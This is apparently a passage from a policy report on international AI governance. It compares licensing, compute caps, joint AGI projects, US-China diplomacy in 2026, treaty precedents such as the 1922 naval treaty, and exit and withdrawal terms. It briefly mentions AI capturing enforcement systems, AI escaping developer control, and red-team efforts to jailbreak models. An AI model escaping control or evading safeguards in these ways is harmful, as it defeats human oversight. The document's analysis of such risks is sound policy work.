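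Bengio warned in 2023 that licences and restrictions on sharing powerful models could give the few permitted laboratories dangerous amounts of power. If only four companies held licences, they could keep prices high or reserve their best models for themselves, without fear that a new company would undercut them. They could use regular safety meetings to coordinate.

Hadshar and Davidson suggest ways to limit a leading company's power that could also apply here. A government could require the leader to sell cheap online access to models close to its best. It could also require the leader to sell other AGI projects the weights of models trained with a tenth of its best model's effective compute. If Ash's best model took 10²⁶ FLOP, its rivals could buy one trained with the equivalent of 10²⁵ FLOP. But selling weights to more companies makes theft more likely, and restricting sales to licensed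 companies would benefit only the existing group. Cheap online access is easier to combine with a licensing regime, if the regulator sets the price.

The regulator is then the most valuable target for capture. Besides lobbying for rules that suit it, Ash could hire the regulator's former officials. Aldia's government could capture the regulator more directly by appointing loyal managers and refusing licences to companies that supported the opposition. A captured regulator would remove their competitors, so neither would have to build a secret laboratory.

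Powerful enforcement tools make capture more dangerous. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) warns that people or AI that capture a central enforcement system could disable it, bypass it or turn it into a weapon. An official who could switch off every large data centre to stop a dangerous training run could also switch off those that served a newspaper or a rival party.

*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) discusses two safeguards that could limit this power. Some rules would expire unless lawmakers renewed them, and independent oversight bodies could demand evidence. An AI regulator could adopt both, but its ban on dangerous training should stay in force when its wider powers expire. Otherwise, a company could restart the race by persuading lawmakers not to renew the ban.

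Joint inspectors would add a check that a national regulator lacks, because Boria's staff would gain nothing by protecting Ash or Aldia's president. The inspectors would have less reason to object if both governments wanted AI to spy on their own citizens. To catch such abuse, the audit reports would also have to go to courts, legislatures and countries without a frontier laboratory to protect.

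## Judging whether governments would agree

Outside checks on a regulator or a joint laboratory work only if the most powerful governments accept them, which means giving up powers they now have. The United States leads in AI, so it would lose the most under rules that treat everyone equally, while China has little reason to sign rules that keep it in second place.

### What each party would give up and gain

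| Regime | United States | China | US allies | Leading companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint monopoly led by the US (Intelsat for AGI) | Shares profits and some major decisions; keeps daily control | Stops frontier training; gets a minority stake or restricted access | Help to pay; gain votes on major decisions | Lose frontier work unless the project hires them |
| Joint monopoly with China as an equal (MAGIC) | Gives up its lead and its own frontier laboratories; gains an end to the race | Gives up its laboratories; gains an equal place in the only project | Share the benefits, though few see the research | Lose frontier work and many researchers |
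| Equal compute cap | Gives up its lead in training compute; gains a rival that also stops | Gives up larger runs; gains parity in the size of runs | Give up little, because few train frontier models | Keep their businesses but cancel larger models |
| Licensing | Accepts checks on its companies; keeps its lead | Accepts the same checks, and perhaps limits on publishing weights | Gain safer imports and some say over standards | Bear costs and delays; gain protection from careless rivals |
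| Mutual deterrence | Gives up any bid for dominance | Gives up any bid for dominance | Gain little influence | Risk sabotage |
| Tiered regime | Gives up national work above the limit; gains a share in the joint laboratory | The same | Might join the laboratory | Keep their work below the limit |

A regime that Washington would find easy to sign therefore tends to offer Beijing little, and vice versa. Even licensing would affect the two countries differently. Chinese companies are trying to spread cheap open models around the world, while most leading American models are closed, according to the Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). A rule against publishing the weights of dangerous models would hurt the Chinese companies more.

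### What might bring the United States into a joint project

Under Forethought's plan for Intelsat for AGI, other democracies could encourage the United States to agree by sharing the cost, supplying talented researchers and giving the project priority access to advanced chips. American researchers who distrust a purely national project might also be more willing to join a multinational one and accept stricter security.

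The plan also lists threats that other countries could make against the United States. Countries that make essential chipmaking equipment could refuse to sell it to the United States, or sell it to China instead. Others could close their markets to American AI or start their own AGI programme. If the United States tried to build AGI alone, some might threaten cyberattacks, strikes on data centres or war. MacAskill thinks these threats might not need to be very credible, because the United States would keep control of most decisions. But most of the proposed founders rely on American military protection, so the United States could threaten them in return.

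Sharing the cost is a weaker incentive to join than it looks. For a $1 trillion training run, the United States would pay $520 billion for its 52 per cent of the equity, or about $580 billion if the investors also covered the 10 per cent reserved for countries in good standing. That would save a lot of money for a government that had already decided to pay for the whole run. But private investors currently pay for most American frontier AI, so joining would add hundreds of billions of dollars to US government spending.

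MacAskill considers two views that American leaders might hold. In the first, they expect AI to matter about as much as electricity or the internet, and cost-sharing matters more. In the second, they take an intelligence explosion seriously and might expect training methods to become 100,000 times more efficient within a year, or the economy to double every year. They would accept much larger costs, and other countries' extreme threats would become more believable. MacAskill thinks a joint project is more likely in the second case but expects the first to be closer to what happens.

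Leaders who expect an explosion might also try to win it alone. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that after meeting Xi Jinping in November 2026, Donald Trump said "whoever wins SI wins" (SI is short for "super intelligence", his administration's term). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that he has also called the technology "almost completely good". Someone who believes AI will be decisive and fairly safe has a strong reason to race. Persuading such a leader that an explosion is near could backfire unless the leader also came to fear losing control of the AI.

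### What companies and governments did in 2026

Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* appeared on 12 September, two months after an employees' letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. He called for slower development and said a global slowdown would need China's cooperation, but he also wanted to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips. In a television interview, he said a "speed limit" on AI progress was a long-term aim and would probably be very difficult to achieve. According to ANI's report of the essay, Anthropic made a smaller, immediate commitment to admit outside evaluators, and OpenAI said it would do the same.

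The White House accord of 29 September was also voluntary. Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, endorsed internal controls and outside auditors, but NDTV Profit reported that the accord was not legally enforceable. These promises may make the companies more careful, but none of them obliges a company to train a smaller model.

Both governments object to slowing down on the terms available. Trump says regulation could let China overtake the United States. Frudd quotes him as open to "reasonable" rules, but not to ones that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". David Sacks, one of his main AI advisers, said China had "already rejected" slowing down.

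Beijing's public statements are less definite than that. Its foreign ministry accused Amodei of "fearmongering", and the state-run *Global Times* objected to his proposals for containing China. A social media account linked to Chinese state media said serious talks could begin only after the United States showed that safety rules worked on its own companies. Associated Press also quotes Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, as saying there was a growing need to cooperate. These statements suggest that China would reject a slowdown designed to preserve the American lead, but they don't show how it would respond to an equal one.

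China has offered its own framework for global governance. In July it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 founding members, including Russia and Pakistan. Xi has also asked the BRICS group of emerging economies to speed up work on a global framework and set up an open-source AI community. These proposals could give poorer countries more influence and better access to AI, but the Associated Press mentions no limit on training in any of them. The United States works on AI supply chains with Japan, Britain, Australia and others through its own grouping, Pax Silica.

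The two governments have made some direct progress:

- **May:** China announced after a summit in Beijing that the two sides would hold talks on AI. Washington had issued no matching statement by June, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026).
- **September:** Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting serious AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other.
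- **10 November:** Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).
- **19 November:** Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that AI should not carry out major military actions without human involvement.

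The Shenzhen understanding is weaker than a treaty, and its content is uncertain. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included it. China's official news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), said only that Xi had called for AI to stay under human control. The understanding is nominally broader than the one Joe Biden reached with Xi in 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But it neither makes clear what it forbids nor provides a way to verify compliance, and *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) argues that a ban on particular military uses needs both.

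Trump and Xi's agreement that military AI decisions should involve humans does not slow the AI race. Bessent said that it had "nothing to do with competition" and that American laboratories must keep their lead. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US government tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those in foreign data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

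The G20, a group of large economies, has moved towards lighter regulation. On 2 September all its members, including China, endorsed the non-binding Carolina Principles, an American text that urges governments to avoid creating new AI regulators. The group's leaders are due to meet near Miami on 14 and 15 December, and Eastland's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech* reports that they will consider adopting the text then. The Rio Times' *G20 Heads to Miami Without a Consensus* notes that the group's foreign ministers could not agree on a joint statement in October.

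The heads of the laboratories sent mixed messages there too. OpenAI's Sam Altman supported the administration's light-touch approach at the September meeting, according to Eastland. He and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also called for international standards and oversight, according to InfoCom's *Συναίνεση του G20 σε αμερικανικό πλαίσιο για πιο ευέλικτους κανόνες ΤΝ* (2026). Companies may sincerely want common rules but oppose any rule that applies to them before others.

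### "We can't verify"

Sacks gives a more specific reason for refusing a deal. He argues that the United States could check what the Soviet Union was doing during the Cold War, but that with Chinese AI "we don't have trust and we can't verify".

Sacks is largely right about rules that depend on knowing what every data centre is computing, but inspectors could start counting chips soon if governments let them in. His objection is therefore stronger against a low compute cap next year than against a limit on the number of chips at known sites. It is also partly circular, since neither country will develop good inspection methods if both assume they will never use them.

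Past agreements suggest that difficulty alone need not stop governments from agreeing. AMC Insights (2026) finds that the most durable verification regimes appeared when adversaries stood to lose everything if the other side cheated undetected and had no other way to catch it. Leaders who expected superintelligence to be decisive would meet the first condition, but they might prefer spying to inspections if they thought they could learn enough that way.

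### Have great powers ever accepted such limits?

Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, classify regimes by who enforces them and by whether they govern a technology's development, its spread or its use. They think only four kinds could restrain military AI:

- **Non-proliferation plus norms of use ("NPT+"):** a few powers keep the technology, agree on how to use it, stop others from getting it and compensate them.
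- **Verifiable limits:** states cap what everyone may develop, or an international agency supervises the work.
- **International monopoly:** one body controls the most advanced technology.
- **Hegemony:** one country or company gets so far ahead that nobody can catch up.

"International Monopoly or Capped Competition" claims that only the first multilateral option has a strong historical precedent. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 required little of the five states that already had nuclear weapons. The tenth state to get the bomb also changes the balance of power much less than the first state did. Officials can track goods crossing borders without examining everything that happens inside a rival's laboratories.

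By contrast, the paper finds no clear case of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. The major powers that joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had nuclear weapons as a substitute. The convention also had no inspections, and the Soviet Union violated it flagrantly. The United States accepted treaty limits on missile defences in 1972, when the defences did not work well, and withdrew once they looked more promising.

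The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a harder case. It limited battleships, which *Five Arms Control Lessons* (Costlow, 2022) describes as the ultimate symbols of military power at the time. Britain, Japan and the United States scrapped many of them. But Japan secretly built ships slightly larger than the treaty allowed, as 19FortyFive points out, and the treaty had no provision for inspection. It is a precedent for great powers limiting an important weapon, though not for verifying the limit.

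Great powers have accepted inspections too. The paper's list of treaties includes inspections under the 1987 agreement that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. For START I and New START, the paper lists only remote monitoring, although both treaties also provided for on-site inspections. These treaties limited weapons that both countries already had in large numbers, so they do not disprove the paper's claim about development. But "no precedent" would be false if it meant that Washington and Moscow had never let each other's inspectors in.

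The claim is probably true as worded, but it rests on very few cases. Once we exclude weak weapons, weapons with substitutes and limits on deployment, nuclear weapons are almost the only technology left. The failure to control them in 1946 is a warning, but one failure isn't enough to establish a pattern.

NPT+, the well-tested option, also does not solve the main problem. The NPT helped keep the number of nuclear states small, but the Soviet arsenal and both superpowers' stocks of long-range warheads continued to grow after it. Emery-Xu and colleagues accept that NPT+ would be insufficient if the leading powers always had an incentive to cut corners. They conclude that it is too soon to say which regime is most feasible.

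NPT+ would also need China to be a member of the club. American export controls resemble the non-proliferation part of such a regime, but they treat China as an outsider.

### What a seven-month lead does to a bargain

Finke estimates that Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months, a gap that gives both governments a reason to hesitate to sign an agreement. If an agreement stopped American progress, China might erase the American lead by cheating unnoticed for seven months. Beijing, meanwhile, is close enough to hope that it can catch up.

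The terms of a cap would decide what happened to that lead. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, as in the earlier example, it grows about 4.3-fold in seven months. If a proportional cap froze each side's compute, growth would slow to threefold a year, and closing the same gap would take about 16 months. A proportional cap could therefore more than double the American lead, measured in months. An equal cap would instead remove whatever part of the lead came from having more chips.

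Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that limits are easiest to agree on before one country gets far ahead. The leading country may also overestimate its advantage. President Truman insisted that the Soviet Union would "never" build an atomic bomb, despite Oppenheimer's warning. Trump says that the United States leads in AI "by a lot", and Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in chips. A lead in chips can be much longer than a lead in models, so American officials might overestimate how much time they have and therefore refuse a deal.

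The blog post *Tripartite Arms Control* draws a different lesson from 1922, arguing that major breakthroughs in arms control have depended on rivals' fear of American power. The two arguments are compatible. A lead makes the follower more willing to sign but the leader less willing to offer terms, so it helps produce an agreement only if the leader is prepared to give it up in exchange.

### What a severe incident could change

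An equal low cap, a ban on research and a joint monopoly that includes China all look politically infeasible now, even after the AI-driven attacks on companies and other organisations earlier in 2026. InfoCom reports that the attacks were part of the background to the September G20 meeting, which still endorsed light regulation.

A much worse incident could change leaders' minds quickly, but its effect would depend on whom they blamed. Each country might see the danger as shared if an AI escaped its developer's control and damaged both, whereas Washington would be more likely to speed up AI development if a Chinese model shut down American hospitals. Bessent already argues that American laboratories at the frontier are the best defence against attacks that use Chinese models.

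The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 scared Washington and Moscow into limited agreements. Within a year, they had set up a hotline and banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They did not ban underground tests, because they could not agree on inspections, and they continued to build warheads. A frightening AI incident might similarly produce only the agreements that governments already knew how to check.

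It would not immediately create the institutions to run them. Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has more experts in testing frontier models than any other part of the government, but it cannot block a release. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director after four days because he had worked at Anthropic. China also lacks an evaluator with clear authority. An earlier US-Chinese channel, which began in Geneva in May 2024, did not continue after the American presidency changed hands. Before a crisis, governments could fix some of these weaknesses and draft a treaty to save time later.

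### Building on the steps already taken

Common testing is the easiest next step. Asia Society expects the two countries to take at least one or two years to build technical channels and reach a few narrow agreements, starting with risks they both recognise. Testing for AI help with biological or nuclear weapons might be the least contentious, because neither government wants that knowledge to spread. Cyberattacks are more sensitive, since each country suspects the other of carrying them out.

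Shared tests could grow into a licensing regime if both governments gave an agency the power to refuse to license a model. The Carolina Principles discourage new regulators, so existing ones might need that power. Allies could also start without China. Under Trager and colleagues' proposed certification plan, states could restrict trade with countries that lacked adequate rules, but the threat would be weak without American support.

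The incident channel could lead towards a compute cap. Washington and Beijing might first define a serious incident, then agree to give notice of training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP. The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar agreement in 1988 to give notice of long-range missile launches. Giving notice is a small burden and restricts nobody, but it would give inspectors a declaration to check. The two governments could later exchange chip counts and turn the notice threshold into a limit. A limit would require Washington to accept a restriction on its own companies, and nothing it signed in 2026 contains one.

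Pax Silica could become the core of an American-led joint project, because four of its members, the United States, Japan, Britain and Australia, are among the nine founders that MacAskill proposes. They would have to go beyond securing supplies to share ownership of the project and close their other frontier projects. A joint laboratory with China has no comparable starting point. Years of shared testing and inspections might create one, and a tiered regime could then begin with a small joint laboratory that studied safety without training the most capable models.

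## Planning how long the regime lasts and how it ends

Governments that signed an agreement would have to keep it working while AI methods improved and new leaders took office. They would also need a way to end it, since most supporters of a cap or a joint monopoly expect people to build more advanced AI eventually.

### What wears a regime down

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett describes 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI. He thinks four of them, such as states refusing inspections, are reversible, and six are difficult to reverse. The other five, including better training methods and the release of a dangerous model, would be almost impossible to undo. He is mainly warning governments that have not acted yet, but the same developments could undermine an agreement already in force.

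Smuggled chips leave no sales records for inspectors to follow, and governments that expect a ban may stockpile chips. Barnett expects newly made chips to stay easier to track, because a simpler way of making them is unlikely to appear soon and new manufacturing processes have usually taken decades to mature. But countries that reject inspections could become new suppliers if they obtained today's chipmaking equipment.

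Hidden chips become more dangerous as training methods improve. Suppose inspectors miss 1,000 H100 chips, which could do about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year of training. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, then after three years those chips could produce, in one year, a model that would have taken 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the start.

If cheats learned to spread large training runs across many small sites, governments might limit the memory of unmonitored clusters or ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. Barnett expects a competent cheat could avoid detection by the providers.

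A dangerous model could defeat the regime even if its developer never released it. Inspectors would then have to monitor how people run models as well as how they train them. Developers routinely keep many copies of a model during training, and the weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, so they fit on one ordinary hard drive.

Politics could change too. Barnett expects more opposition to limits as people come to depend on AI and investors fund data centres on the assumption that progress will continue. A war between the United States and China could end cooperation. A new government may also abandon its predecessor's commitments. Finke notes that the United States left the Paris climate agreement, rejoined it, and four years later gave notice of withdrawal again. Any five-year AI agreement would span at least one American presidential election.

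Barnett warns that governments may not recognise a point of no return until they have passed it. He therefore wants them to act early, for instance by requiring new chips to work only once their location is verified, and by encouraging small customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips. He would also keep chipmaking equipment from countries unlikely to accept inspections. These steps would make any later regime easier to enforce, but the last one gives excluded countries a stronger reason to develop their own equipment.

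### The naval cap of 1922

The Washington Naval Treaty is a useful precedent for capped competition because five rivals kept their navies but limited their largest warships. *The Washington Naval Treaty* (Somogyi and Blanton, 2022) attributes the agreement largely to voters' opposition to military spending after the First World War. Britain and the United States could each have 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each, a ratio of 5:5:3:1.7:1.7.

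The governments also destroyed much of what they might have used to break out. According to the official text from FCDO (1924), the British foreign ministry, each navy could keep the ships named on a list. With a few exceptions, the United States, Britain and Japan had to dispose of all their other battleships and battlecruisers, including unfinished ones. Between them they gave up 70 existing or planned ships.

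The treaty did not limit the total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers or submarines. The United States had proposed applying the ratio to smaller warships, but Britain and France objected. The negotiators settled for a maximum size of 10,000 tons per ship and a limit on guns. Navies then competed to build cruisers of exactly that size. A conference in Geneva failed to solve the problem in 1927, and the powers did not agree on limits for these ships until 1930.

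The treaty did limit aircraft carrier tonnage, but most navies had barely begun to use their allowance. It also let each country convert two large hulls into carriers instead of scrapping them, and the United States and Japan each converted two. Somogyi and Blanton argue that these rules played a significant part in the rise of the carrier, which later replaced the battleship as the most important warship.

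A cap on training runs could redirect competition in much the same way, towards better methods or towards running existing models for longer on each problem. If Aldia and Boria took eight years to close such a gap, as the naval powers did with cruisers, threefold yearly improvement in methods would make each calculation about 6,600 times more effective by then. An AI agreement would therefore need to be revised much faster.

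Japan's navy had wanted 70 per cent of the American tonnage and got 60. American codebreakers were reading the Japanese delegation's messages, so the American negotiators knew the lowest ratio Japan would accept. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto still thought the treaty served Japan, because without limits the United States could outbuild Japan by far more than five to three. But officers who resented the ratio gained influence, and on 29 December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would end the treaty.

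Japan gave notice two days before the deadline for ending the treaty at the earliest possible date. Under the treaty's terms, one member's notice ended it for everyone, so it expired on 31 December 1936. Britain, France and the United States signed a weaker successor without Japan. Japan then laid down two large carriers in 1937 and 1938, and the US Congress authorised another carrier in 1938.

The treaty lasted more than 13 years after taking effect, which is impressive for a cap without inspections. Its members also had time to respond when it ended, because large warships take years to build. Aldia and Boria would have much less time if their laboratories kept enough chips to start a forbidden training run immediately.

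### Choosing an exit condition

Finke surveyed agreements on arms, climate and the ozone layer, including the Washington treaty, to see how they ended. None set criteria for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. They mostly explained how a dissatisfied member could leave.

For AI, he considers conditions that would let members raise a compute cap in steps. He judges them by four criteria, in this order of importance:

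- **Accuracy:** whether the condition shows that the risk has really fallen, even if companies try to exploit it.
- **Sovereignty:** whether a state that changes its mind has a lawful way out.
- **Verifiability:** whether everyone can tell when the condition has been met.
- **Precedent:** whether earlier agreements have used it successfully.

| Condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
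|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exit condition | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed term | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| Progress on safety, for example as judged by experts | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Creation of a joint AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |

An agreement without an exit condition can still end. Under the general law of treaties, all the members can agree to end it, and an unforeseen change in circumstances can sometimes justify leaving. Finke thinks a non-member about to overtake the members might count as such a change.

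A fixed term is simple and familiar, but the agreement would end on the set date whether or not AI was safe by then. If companies expected it to lapse, they could spend the final years preparing larger training runs.

A right to withdraw protects a member from unexpected danger, but other members may dispute its reasons for leaving. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many other members still do not recognise the withdrawal.

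Expert consensus scores best on accuracy, but members would have to decide what to ask the experts. Members could ask whether lifting the cap would substantially raise the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years, but governments might disagree with the answer or care more about other harms, such as mass unemployment. Members could instead list specific technical problems for researchers to solve before the cap is lifted.

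One such problem is stopping people from getting harmful answers out of a model. Finke cites a test in which paid testers spent 3,000 hours looking for a single method that worked on ten harmful requests, and none found one. In a later public challenge, several people succeeded within five days. Experts who relied on the first result would have relaxed the rules too early.

Creating a joint project would turn a capped regime into something close to a monopoly. Scher and colleagues list a cautious, globally monitored project among their conditions for ending the halt. Finke assumes that everyone outside the project would remain under the cap. He warns that the project would still need its own rules for when to proceed, and that any country whose membership was required could keep the restrictions in place by refusing to join.

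Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. If the members could not agree on the conditions by the end, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. The idea comes from the ozone agreements, in which governments first committed to research in 1985 and then set binding limits two years later. Finke would impose the limits from the start and leave only the exit conditions for later.

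This plan gives researchers time to learn what a good condition would be, but its default favours whoever wants to race. If Aldia thought it could win, it could refuse both the conditions and the extension, and the cap would lapse. A safer default would keep the cap in force unless the members agreed to change it. Aldia could still leave under the withdrawal clause, but it would have to do so openly and give a reason.

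Finke's concern for sovereignty is a fair reply. He assumes members cannot switch off each other's data centres, so they keep to the agreement mainly to protect their reputations. A government that felt trapped might cheat. A right to withdraw reduces that temptation, provided the notice period is short enough to be useful.

### Why four months' notice?

Finke bases the notice period on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement has just acquired enough chips for a training run at the limit and is starting to build a data centre. The fastest planned gigawatt-scale centre would take 12 months to build, but developers have completed a frontier data centre in around four. A member that gave four months' notice as soon as construction began would therefore be free to respond by the time that country could start training.

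Four months is fairly short compared with other treaties, at the 28th percentile in a study of 86 international agreements. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no country outside the agreement had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

His reasoning suits a high cap, where a run at the limit needs a large new data centre. It works poorly for a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, because a few hundred chips in an existing building could do a run that size. The members would then get little or no warning from construction.

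The other members also need time to react when one leaves. If Ash needed 100 days to train a dangerous model after the notice expired, Boria would have a little over seven months between the announcement and the finished model. It could use those months to negotiate, but it might also prepare its own training run or sabotage Ash's. A longer notice period would help Boria but make withdrawal less useful to Aldia. If inspectors could reliably spot new data centres in non-member countries before construction began, Aldia could give notice earlier, and the members could accept a longer notice period.

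### What happens when each regime ends

When a compute cap ends, several years of growth in training compute could happen within months. Within 100 days of the cap's end, Ash could use the larger data centre from the earlier breakout example to finish a training run a hundred times larger than a 10²⁴ FLOP cap had allowed. In a race where effective compute grew twelvefold a year, the same gain would take about 22 months. If Ash had bought ten times as many chips while the cap was in force, it could finish a run a thousand times larger in those 100 days, a gain that would take 2.8 years in the race.

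Better methods would add to the jump, though laboratories would already have used many of them in their permitted models. The surprises would come from methods that work well only in very large runs, because nobody could have tested them under the cap. Restrictions on research and limits on chips would make the jump smaller by reducing the progress that builds up while the cap is in place.

Finke's gradual increases in the cap would make the end of the regime much safer. If members tripled the cap each year, laboratories would take more than four years to reach training runs a hundred times larger. Inspectors could study the new models at each step and stop the increases if something went wrong.

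The greater danger with a joint monopoly may be that it never ends. Under the draft treaty Forethought published, the United States alone could block releasing a model's weights or letting private companies sell the project's technology. Governments and shareholders would also lose profits if competitors returned. A treaty could set an end date, but members might be unable to enforce it against a project that already controlled superintelligence.

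The members could instead hand over to licensed competition. The project might sell an older model to several companies and let each develop it under common safety rules. Those companies would start almost level. In the race models, rivals take the fewest precautions when they are this close, so the licensing agency would need to be working before the handover. The inspectors who enforced the ban on outsiders should also belong to a separate body from the laboratory, because closing the laboratory could otherwise end the inspections too.

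A licensing regime needs no closing date, because regulators can change its conditions as they learn more. It is more likely to end gradually, through exemptions and weak enforcement that rivals may be slow to notice. Mutual deterrence could end without announcement if Aldia learned to hide Ash's work or protect it from sabotage. In a tiered regime, members could gradually raise the national limit towards the joint laboratory's, or close the laboratory and keep the national limit.

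### Postponing the permanent terms

MacAskill proposes making a joint monopoly's first rules interim to keep them from becoming permanent. His draft treaty requires definitive arrangements within five years of AGI being developed or by 2045, whichever comes sooner. If necessary, an expert committee would decide when the project had built AGI.

Forethought argues that people will design better institutions for a world with superintelligence after more thought and with the AI's help. Until then, each country would have a fixed share of the votes. If votes depended on population, a country might gain control by creating huge numbers of digital citizens. Fixed shares prevent this but could become very unfair if populations changed greatly.

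Interim terms would speed up a first agreement, as they did for Intelsat, and let the founders correct mistakes such as the gaps in the draft's voting rules. But the most important decisions would come before the deadline for replacing those terms. Forethought explains that when the United States negotiated Intelsat's interim terms, it cared most about early choices such as the type of satellite, and could accept less influence later. With AGI, the members would need their influence most when deciding what values to give the system and how to use it, and the project could make those decisions under the interim rules.

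The deadline might also come very late. MacAskill's definition of AGI requires AI to do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can, which, read literally, includes manual work. A system might automate AI research and give its owner enormous power years before robots could replace plumbers, and the five-year period would not yet have started. A government that benefited from the interim terms could also press the committee to delay its decision.

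The draft has no provision for what happens if the negotiators miss the deadline. If the interim rules continued, the United States would keep its majority and have little reason to compromise. A better treaty would start the talks when AI could do a specified share of the project's research, and set a fixed date as a backup in case the members disputed that measurement. If the talks failed, the project would have to stop training more capable models until the founders reached an agreement. As the largest shareholder, the United States would lose the most from a halt, so it would have a reason to settle, as long as the other founders could still enforce the halt.
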